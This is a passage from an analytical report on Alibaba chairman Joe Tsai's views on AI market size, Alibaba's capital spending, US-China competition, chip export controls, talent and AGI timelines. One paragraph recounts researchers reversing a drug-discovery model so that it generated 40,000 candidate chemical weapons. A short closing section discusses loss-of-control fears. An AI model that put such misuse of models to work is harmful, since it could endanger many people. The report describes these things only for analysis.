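This is an inference, as Tsai did not connect them himself. If it is correct, his estimate of the value of human work did not change between the two talks, but he stopped multiplying it by 20 per cent, which made the market five times as large. Constantin reported that in Turin in October Tsai again said about $50 trillion, but for the productivity of knowledge workers. Knowledge workers are only part of the workforce, so the same figure can't be right for both.

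A total addressable market is the most that customers could spend, and actual revenue is usually far smaller. Suppose a law firm pays a lawyer $100,000 a year and finds that AI can do a fifth of the work. That work costs the firm $20,000, but it won't pay $20,000 for software, because it would save nothing. If several suppliers offer equally good models, competition might push the price down to $1,000, or 1 per cent of the lawyer's salary. The same share of $50 trillion would be $500 billion a year, an enormous business but a hundredth of Tsai's figure. These prices are invented, but they show that an investor can learn very little from the size of the wage bill without also knowing the share of work that AI takes over and the price that customers will pay for it.

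Cheap open models make this harder for Alibaba. If they spread as Tsai predicts, no one will be able to charge as much for the work these models can do.

### What Alibaba has spent

Alibaba spent about 120 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure in the year to September 2025, according to its results that November. Its total capital spending, which also covers other assets, was 118 billion yuan between April and September 2026, nearly as much in half the time. Some of the increase came from higher prices for chip components rather than extra capacity.

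Tsai said in Turin that Alibaba had doubled its capital spending on computing infrastructure in each of the past three years. The company's total capital spending rose more slowly in the two latest quarters, by 75 and 60 per cent. The table draws on Alibaba's *Announcement of the June Quarter 2026 Results* (2026) and, for September, on EconoTimes' *Alibaba Cloud Revenue Jumps 53% as Spending Deepens Cash Outflow* (2026) and Ganglani and 饶's *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (2026). Three of the figures for September 2025 are calculated from growth rates.

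| Billion yuan | June quarter 2025 | June quarter 2026 | September quarter 2025 | September quarter 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | 38.7 | 67.7 | 31.5 | 50.5 |
| Free cash flow | −18.8 | −44.7 | −21.8 | −34.5 |
| Adjusted profit, cloud and chips | 2.4 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 8.8 |
| Adjusted profit, AI labs and applications | −3.2 | −13.9 | −3.4 | −10.5 |
| Net profit | 42.4 | 10.4 | 20.6 | 64.4 |

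AI spending explains only part of the 75 per cent fall in Alibaba's net profit in the June quarter, although The Next Web blamed it for the fall. Net profit fell by 31.9 billion yuan, while the loss at the AI labs and applications, which include the Qwen app, widened by 10.6 billion. Alibaba also made less from selling investments and from gains on those it kept, and it wrote down the value of businesses it had bought. The 213 per cent rise in the next quarter is just as misleading, because interest and investment gains came to 73.3 billion yuan, more than the whole net profit.

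Free cash flow, the money left after running costs and capital spending, is a better measure of the strain. If Alibaba buys a chip for 50,000 yuan and uses it for five years, its profit falls by about 10,000 yuan a year, but it pays the full 50,000 up front. In the year to March 2026, Alibaba's free cash flow was negative 46.6 billion yuan, down from positive 73.9 billion the year before, although the company attributed the change partly to its spending on rapid delivery.

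Tsai says that e-commerce produces about $25 billion of free cash flow a year to fund the AI push. That no longer covers all of Alibaba's spending, and in August 2026 the company sold HK$80 billion of new shares to pay for AI. It isn't close to running out of money, since at the end of June it held 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments, more than ten times that quarter's outflow.

The cloud business is profitable, and its revenue rose 53 per cent in the September quarter. Its profit was still 1.7 billion yuan less than the loss at the AI labs and applications, but that gap had narrowed from 8.2 billion a quarter earlier. Wu, the chief executive, has been more willing than Tsai to discuss returns. He reportedly expects spending on AI computing to pay for itself within three years and the company's cash flow to turn positive in the second half of 2028.

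### Have the customers come?

When Tsai gave his warning, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were planning to spend a combined total of about $320 billion in 2025. They expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). In Turin, Tsai estimated spending by the American hyperscalers at about $1 trillion, well above what these four companies have announced.

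So far the companies are short of capacity rather than customers. Microsoft cut its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. *Alphabet, Microsoft earnings reveal surging AI demand as spending soars* (Miller, 2026) reports that demand for AI produced strong cloud growth at both companies. Wu told analysts in November that demand for computing still exceeded supply, ifeng's finance desk reported. He expects Alibaba's cloud growth to slow to between 30 and 45 per cent next year, which he blames on new American chip rules rather than a lack of customers.

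This is good evidence that the American budgets of early 2025 were not too large for the demand that followed. It is weaker evidence about the much larger budgets of 2026, because shortages encourage everyone to order at the same time, and much of what companies order now won't be in use until 2027 or later.

If the four companies spend $730 billion this year on equipment that lasts five years, they have to recover $146 billion a year. If half of the resulting revenue goes on electricity, staff and other running costs, they need about $292 billion a year in extra sales to break even. Some of that will come from better advertising and search rather than from selling AI. The consultant Matthieu Courtecuisse gave a much higher estimate at the May conference, saying that about $1 trillion of AI investment requires $5 trillion of revenue, according to the Milken Institute's transcript.

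Oracle's shares fell by 30 per cent in a month in late 2025 as investors reacted to its plan to take on more debt, largely for AI chips, according to Fortune (2025).

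## What does he say about the race with the United States, chip controls and talent?

At the All-In Summit in September 2025, one of Tsai's hosts was David Sacks, an investor and the White House's adviser on AI. Sacks said that the United States had to win the AI race. Tsai asked to respond and told him that "there's no such thing as winning the race", as Telecomlive quoted him.

### The exchange with Sacks

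Sacks took his argument from political scientist John Mearsheimer, who had spoken at the summit a year earlier. No authority stands above states, so a country in trouble can't call 911. It has to protect itself, and it is safest when it is much more powerful than the next country. Trade can make two countries both richer, but they can't both gain power relative to each other. Sacks therefore called the balance of power zero-sum "to some degree", though he said economics was not. He added that if he were Chinese he would want China to be the most powerful country, according to Speak AI's transcript.

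Tsai replied that he doubted AI models had network effects like those of an online marketplace. There, more sellers attract more buyers, who attract more sellers, so the largest marketplace tends to keep growing. He pointed out that one AI model leads this week and another overtakes it the next. Graylin gives some support for this in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society. He cites data from the coding tool Cursor, whose most-used model changed nearly every month in 2025.

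But if a few American companies keep taking the lead from one another, the lead stays in the United States, which is what Sacks cares about. Washington's case for a race rests on the fear that the first country to build AGI could gain a permanent advantage, not on network effects. Graylin rejects this and notes that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. But he puts the current gap in AI at two to three months, so a four-year lead would be very long.

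Tsai also said that China was a peaceful nation that had not started a war in thirty or forty years. His answer concerns China's intentions, while Mearsheimer's theory focuses on power because no state can be sure how a stronger rival will behave later.

### Adoption as the measure of winning

Tsai then defined winning as adopting AI faster. He wanted the United States to put more resources into spreading the technology, and said that Alibaba's small models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, helped adoption because they could run on phones and laptops. He repeated the idea in Hong Kong that November. At Stanford he said the winner would be the society with the most people using AI and benefiting from it.

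Under Tsai's definition, countries are still racing each other. If AI makes workers more productive, the country that adopts it faster will grow faster, and a larger economy can pay for a larger army. Sacks could therefore accept the definition and still want America to win.

As evidence, Tsai cited a survey in which 8 per cent of Chinese firms had used AI in their business the year before, a share that was now "approaching half". He did not name the survey, and such figures depend heavily on who is surveyed and what counts as use. In 2025 the US Census Bureau found that about 9 per cent of American firms used AI to produce goods or services, while a worldwide McKinsey survey, which included more large companies, found that 78 per cent of organisations used it in at least one part of the business. If Tsai's two figures came from different questionnaires, much of the increase could be due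 to differences between the surveys rather than wider use of AI.

He was right about the government's target. The "AI Plus" policy that China's State Council issued in August 2025 calls for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. This target covers products across society, so it is not a continuation of the survey's figures for firms. A phone with a built-in assistant might count even if its owner never used it. Neither figure measures whether people benefit, which is half of Tsai's definition.

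The policy does fit his account of China's priorities. Speakers at a Davos panel on it broadly agreed that China was treating AI as a way to make the whole economy more productive rather than as a race to AGI, according to Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*.

### Can companies race while countries do not?

Tsai said at Stanford GSB that companies are racing each other in AI, but that it "shouldn't be a race between countries". He compared access to AI with access to water and air, and asked his audience to imagine one country denying another something essential to life. He said everyone should share benefits such as software that detects early pancreatic cancer. He understood the view that whoever develops military AI faster will have supremacy, but said "let's just limit that to the military field".

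Graylin uses game theory to make a similar division between commercial AI and national security. He compares commercial AI to a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together and each is willing to help if he trusts the other to. He compares national security to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better in a single round by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Cooperation can last in both games if the players play repeatedly, but it is much easier in the stag hunt.

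Governments can't easily keep the two games apart, because the same chips and models serve both. In 2022 researchers reversed the scoring of a small commercial drug-discovery model so that it looked for poisons. Running on a desktop computer, it generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons within six hours, according to AI Proem's *Virtual Fireside*. Armed forces use commercial models too. Graylin cites reports that the United States planned operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model then 20 months old.

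Tsai's support for open models makes it harder to separate civilian from military use of AI, since an army can download Alibaba's Qwen as easily as a hospital can. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of giving the Chinese military technical support for operations against American targets. Alibaba denied the accusation.

Both governments also treat AI companies as national assets. White reports in *Eight Days in China* that China's planning agency ordered Meta in April 2026 to undo its purchase of Manus, a start-up that Chinese engineers had founded and later moved to Singapore. Less than two months later, Washington cut off access to Anthropic's most powerful models. Graylin describes Chinese AI companies as fierce commercial rivals, but says the state can still direct them when it sees a critical national interest. Tsai's statement about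 what "shouldn't" happen is a reasonable recommendation, but it does not describe how the two governments behave.

### Did the chip controls help?

The United States imposed broad restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Sellers need a licence for chips above certain performance limits, and the controls also cover chipmaking machines. The US government has since loosened some rules, for example by allowing sales of Nvidia's H200. The Chinese government then required Chinese companies to get its approval before buying. Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China.

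Chinese companies that couldn't import certain chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

In April 2024 Tsai spoke of the chip controls only as a problem. He told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that Chinese technology companies were "possibly two years behind" the leading American ones (Le, 2024, *Chinese firms lag behind US peers in AI development 'by two years'*). According to TechNode (2024), he thought the controls were part of the reason. He said they had "definitely affected" Alibaba by limiting the high-end computing it could offer its cloud customers, and he expected the trouble to last into the medium term. Alibaba had also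 blamed the controls when it cancelled the separate listing of its cloud arm.

By October 2026 Tsai was describing benefits of the chip controls. His interviewer in Turin asked whether limits on China, including those controls, had pushed its companies to innovate. Tsai agreed, and likened the companies to children whose families have little money. "If you are scraping all along, that drives you," Constantin quoted him as saying. HKU Business School's summary of his November 2025 lecture in Hong Kong, given between the two interviews, lists the strengths he saw in Chinese AI but does not mention chip shortages.

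The two views are compatible, because a chip shortage can hold a company back and also lead it to use its chips more carefully. Chinese researchers have been adapting their algorithms to run well on domestic chips, which is "a hallmark of innovation under constraint", according to a comment from King's College London. But Tsai's argument leaves out how much the same engineers would have achieved with more chips.

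As a made-up example, suppose scarcity leads a Chinese lab to make its training three times as efficient, while an American rival has ten times as many chips. The Chinese lab can do three units of work to the American lab's ten. If the Chinese lab publishes its method, as DeepSeek did, the American lab can copy it and do thirty units. Graylin also expects most advances by Chinese labs to reach American models quickly, because those labs release so much of their work.

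People who build Chinese models have complained about the shortage. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Lin Junyang, then Qwen's technical lead, told the Beijing summit in January 2026 that serving existing demand used up most of his team's computing, while American labs could spend heavily on next-generation research. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. Lin partly agreed with Tsai, however, because he thought poor labs had a reason, which rich ones lacked, to design their algorithms and computing systems together.

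Many outside observers think the controls are working. Smith (2026) writes in *Scoring the Jensen-Dwarkesh debate* that they are holding back Chinese AI. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a former US National Security Council official argues that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer of AI chips, can't catch Nvidia. He served in the administration that imposed the controls, so he has a policy to defend. Graylin opposes most of the controls but accepts that they have limited Chinese chip makers in the near term and left them one to two generations behind.

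The strongest evidence for Tsai's view is that the gap between Chinese and American models has narrowed while the controls have tightened. Graylin puts the gap at two to three months, down from an earlier estimate of 12 to 14. This is good evidence that the controls have not kept China far behind, but chip scarcity may not have helped narrow the gap. Chinese labs were renting chips abroad, and some may have trained their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation that Graylin says most labs use on one another. The size of the gap also depends on the test. In government evaluations of cyberattack and defence skills, the strongest Chinese open model scored about half as high as the leading American model, according to AI Proem.

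Tsai's 2024 prediction that China would eventually make its own advanced chips looks more plausible now. In September 2026 Alibaba presented the Zhenwu V900, which it called the most powerful AI chip in China (Chan, 2026, *Alibaba says it built the 'most powerful AI chip in China'*). The company says the chip has three times the computing power of its predecessor and can train models with a trillion parameters. Mass production is due to begin in early 2027, according to Yicai Global. The "most powerful" claim compares the V900 with other Chinese chips, so it does not show how far the V900 is behind Nvidia's best.

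Alibaba's own plans don't suggest that it sees scarcity as an advantage. Tsai urged Chinese companies to spend more on infrastructure four months before he praised "scraping", and Wu expects the new American rules to slow the cloud business.

### Engineers, electricity and factories

In Hong Kong, Tsai named energy, cheap data-centre construction and a deep supply of science and engineering graduates as China's strengths. In Turin he added manufacturing. According to 陈, he said that China accounts for about 30 per cent of world industrial output and that its factories have gathered valuable data for training models. He expects China's complete supply chains for electric cars and robots to become an advantage as AI moves into physical machines. Graylin's figures support this, showing that China installs 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots. Factory data is hard to pool, though,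 because manufacturers have good reasons to keep their methods from competitors.

China has a large energy advantage. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Goldman Sachs expects the country to have about 400 gigawatts of spare power capacity by 2030, three times what the world's data centres will need. Electricity in China's western provinces can cost as little as five cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre that draws 400 megawatts all year uses about 3.5 billion kilowatt-hours, which would cost $175 million at that price and $298 million at 8.5 cents, roughly the American industrial average.

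The difference of about $120 million a year is small beside the cost of the chips, which is several billion dollars for a site of that size. Cheap power can't replace chips, but it helps more by letting a Chinese company afford to run less efficient ones. Spare grid capacity also means the company doesn't have to wait years for a connection. Cheaper labour and faster building lower construction costs too, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*.

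China also produces one and a half to two times as many PhDs relevant to AI as the United States, and its AI engineers earn about $57,000 a year, Fortune (2026) reported in June. Many specialists trained in China have worked elsewhere. The think tank MacroPolo studied researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted in 2022. Of the top fifth, 47 per cent had taken their first degree in China, but only 28 per cent worked there. For the United States, the figures were 18 and 42 per cent. The share working in China had risen sharply since 2019, and Fortune reports that many researchers are now returning, so the advantage Tsai describes is probably growing.

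At the All-In Summit, Tsai said that education was the first thing America could learn from China. He praised parents who push their children towards the college entrance exam, and complained that the teachers' union was getting in the way in America. In the same answer, he said that parents who send their children abroad want the Ivy League or Stanford, which is a compliment to the American system. His co-founder Jack Ma, however, told a meeting Tsai attended that schools should spend less time on rote memorisation and exam drilling and more on curiosity and imagination, according to Yicai Global's *Jack Ma and Top Alibaba, Ant Executives Discuss Schooling Changes*.

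Tsai also credits the intensity of Chinese engineers, and he meant his story of the cancelled New Year holiday as praise. In Paris in June 2025 he also pointed to Chinese consumers, who already used an "application-rich ecosystem" of apps that companies constantly revised, China Daily reported. Such an ecosystem helps adoption more than long hours do, because a company with hundreds of millions of users can quickly offer them AI.

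He advised students in Hong Kong to learn coding for its logic, data science to find meaning in data, and psychology to design systems that suit people. He described similar advice in 2017, when he said he had told his daughter, who wanted to study computer science, to add statistics and psychology (The Star, 2017).

The large supply of graduates makes Chinese AI cheap to develop, but it is also a source of the anxiety about jobs that Tsai described, as a degree may no longer be enough to find work. He told the summit that China had about 10 million new graduates a year and youth unemployment of 18 per cent, which he blamed partly on a long property slump. He also said that AI was writing perhaps 30 per cent of Alibaba's code and that the company didn't "have to hire as many people".

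### AGI and control

At the end of the session, Sacks asked whether people in China feared an out-of-control superintelligence or whether that was "just an American thing". Tsai said that people in government didn't talk about it much because they believed they could control it, perhaps better than American society could, though he acknowledged "some lingering fears". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had just predicted AGI in five to ten years, but Tsai thought it was "probably twenty years from now" because a "general" AI would have to apply principles to situations it had never seen.

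Chinese officials have some grounds for confidence. They review models before public release, Graylin notes, and can order a company to withdraw a service. But they can learn little from a chatbot's answers about how a more capable system would act on its own, and they can't recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The government also wasn't as quiet as Tsai suggested. That month, Chinese standards bodies published a new version of the country's AI safety framework that made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

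Wu already had more ambitious goals for AI than Tsai, his chairman. Later that September, he told Alibaba's annual cloud conference that AGI was certain to arrive and that the ultimate goal was superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Speaking to Stanford students six months later, Tsai warned against building data centres for the sake of AGI.

At the 2026 conference Wu predicted that machines would eventually do 99.9 per cent of cognitive work, up from less than 3 per cent today. Machines would then do about 1,000 times as much thinking as people, which is where he got his headline figure. Yicai Global's account gives no date for his forecast, so it doesn't strictly contradict Tsai's twenty-year estimate. But it assumes a technology that Tsai had expected in the 2040s, and Wu, not Tsai, runs Alibaba's AI work.

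Progress in 2026 has made the twenty-year estimate much harder to defend. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Tsai's test was whether AI could apply principles to something new, and in mathematics it now can, since nobody could have shown it how to solve an open problem. Mathematics suits AI unusually well because computers can check proofs, so success there doesn't establish that a system is general.

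Tsai's answer to Sacks took less than a minute. He didn't discuss AI safety in more detail at Stanford, and HKU Business School's summary of his lecture doesn't mention the subject. By September 2026, AI safety had become part of the argument over the race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among American AI leaders who called Chinese AI a threat and also wanted development to slow down, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China's Alibaba Unveils New Powerful Chip And Ambitious AI Model Plans* (2026). Jing (2026) reported in *Chinese tech firms deepen open source push amid AI pacing debate* that Chinese companies were meanwhile pressing ahead with open tools and large-scale deployment.

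If AI is a race among companies, no company can safely slow down alone, and a government can restrain only the companies it has power over. A general slowdown would need an agreement between the United States and China. Tsai told Sacks there was "a lot of room for cooperation" between the two countries, but his examples were medicine and biology.
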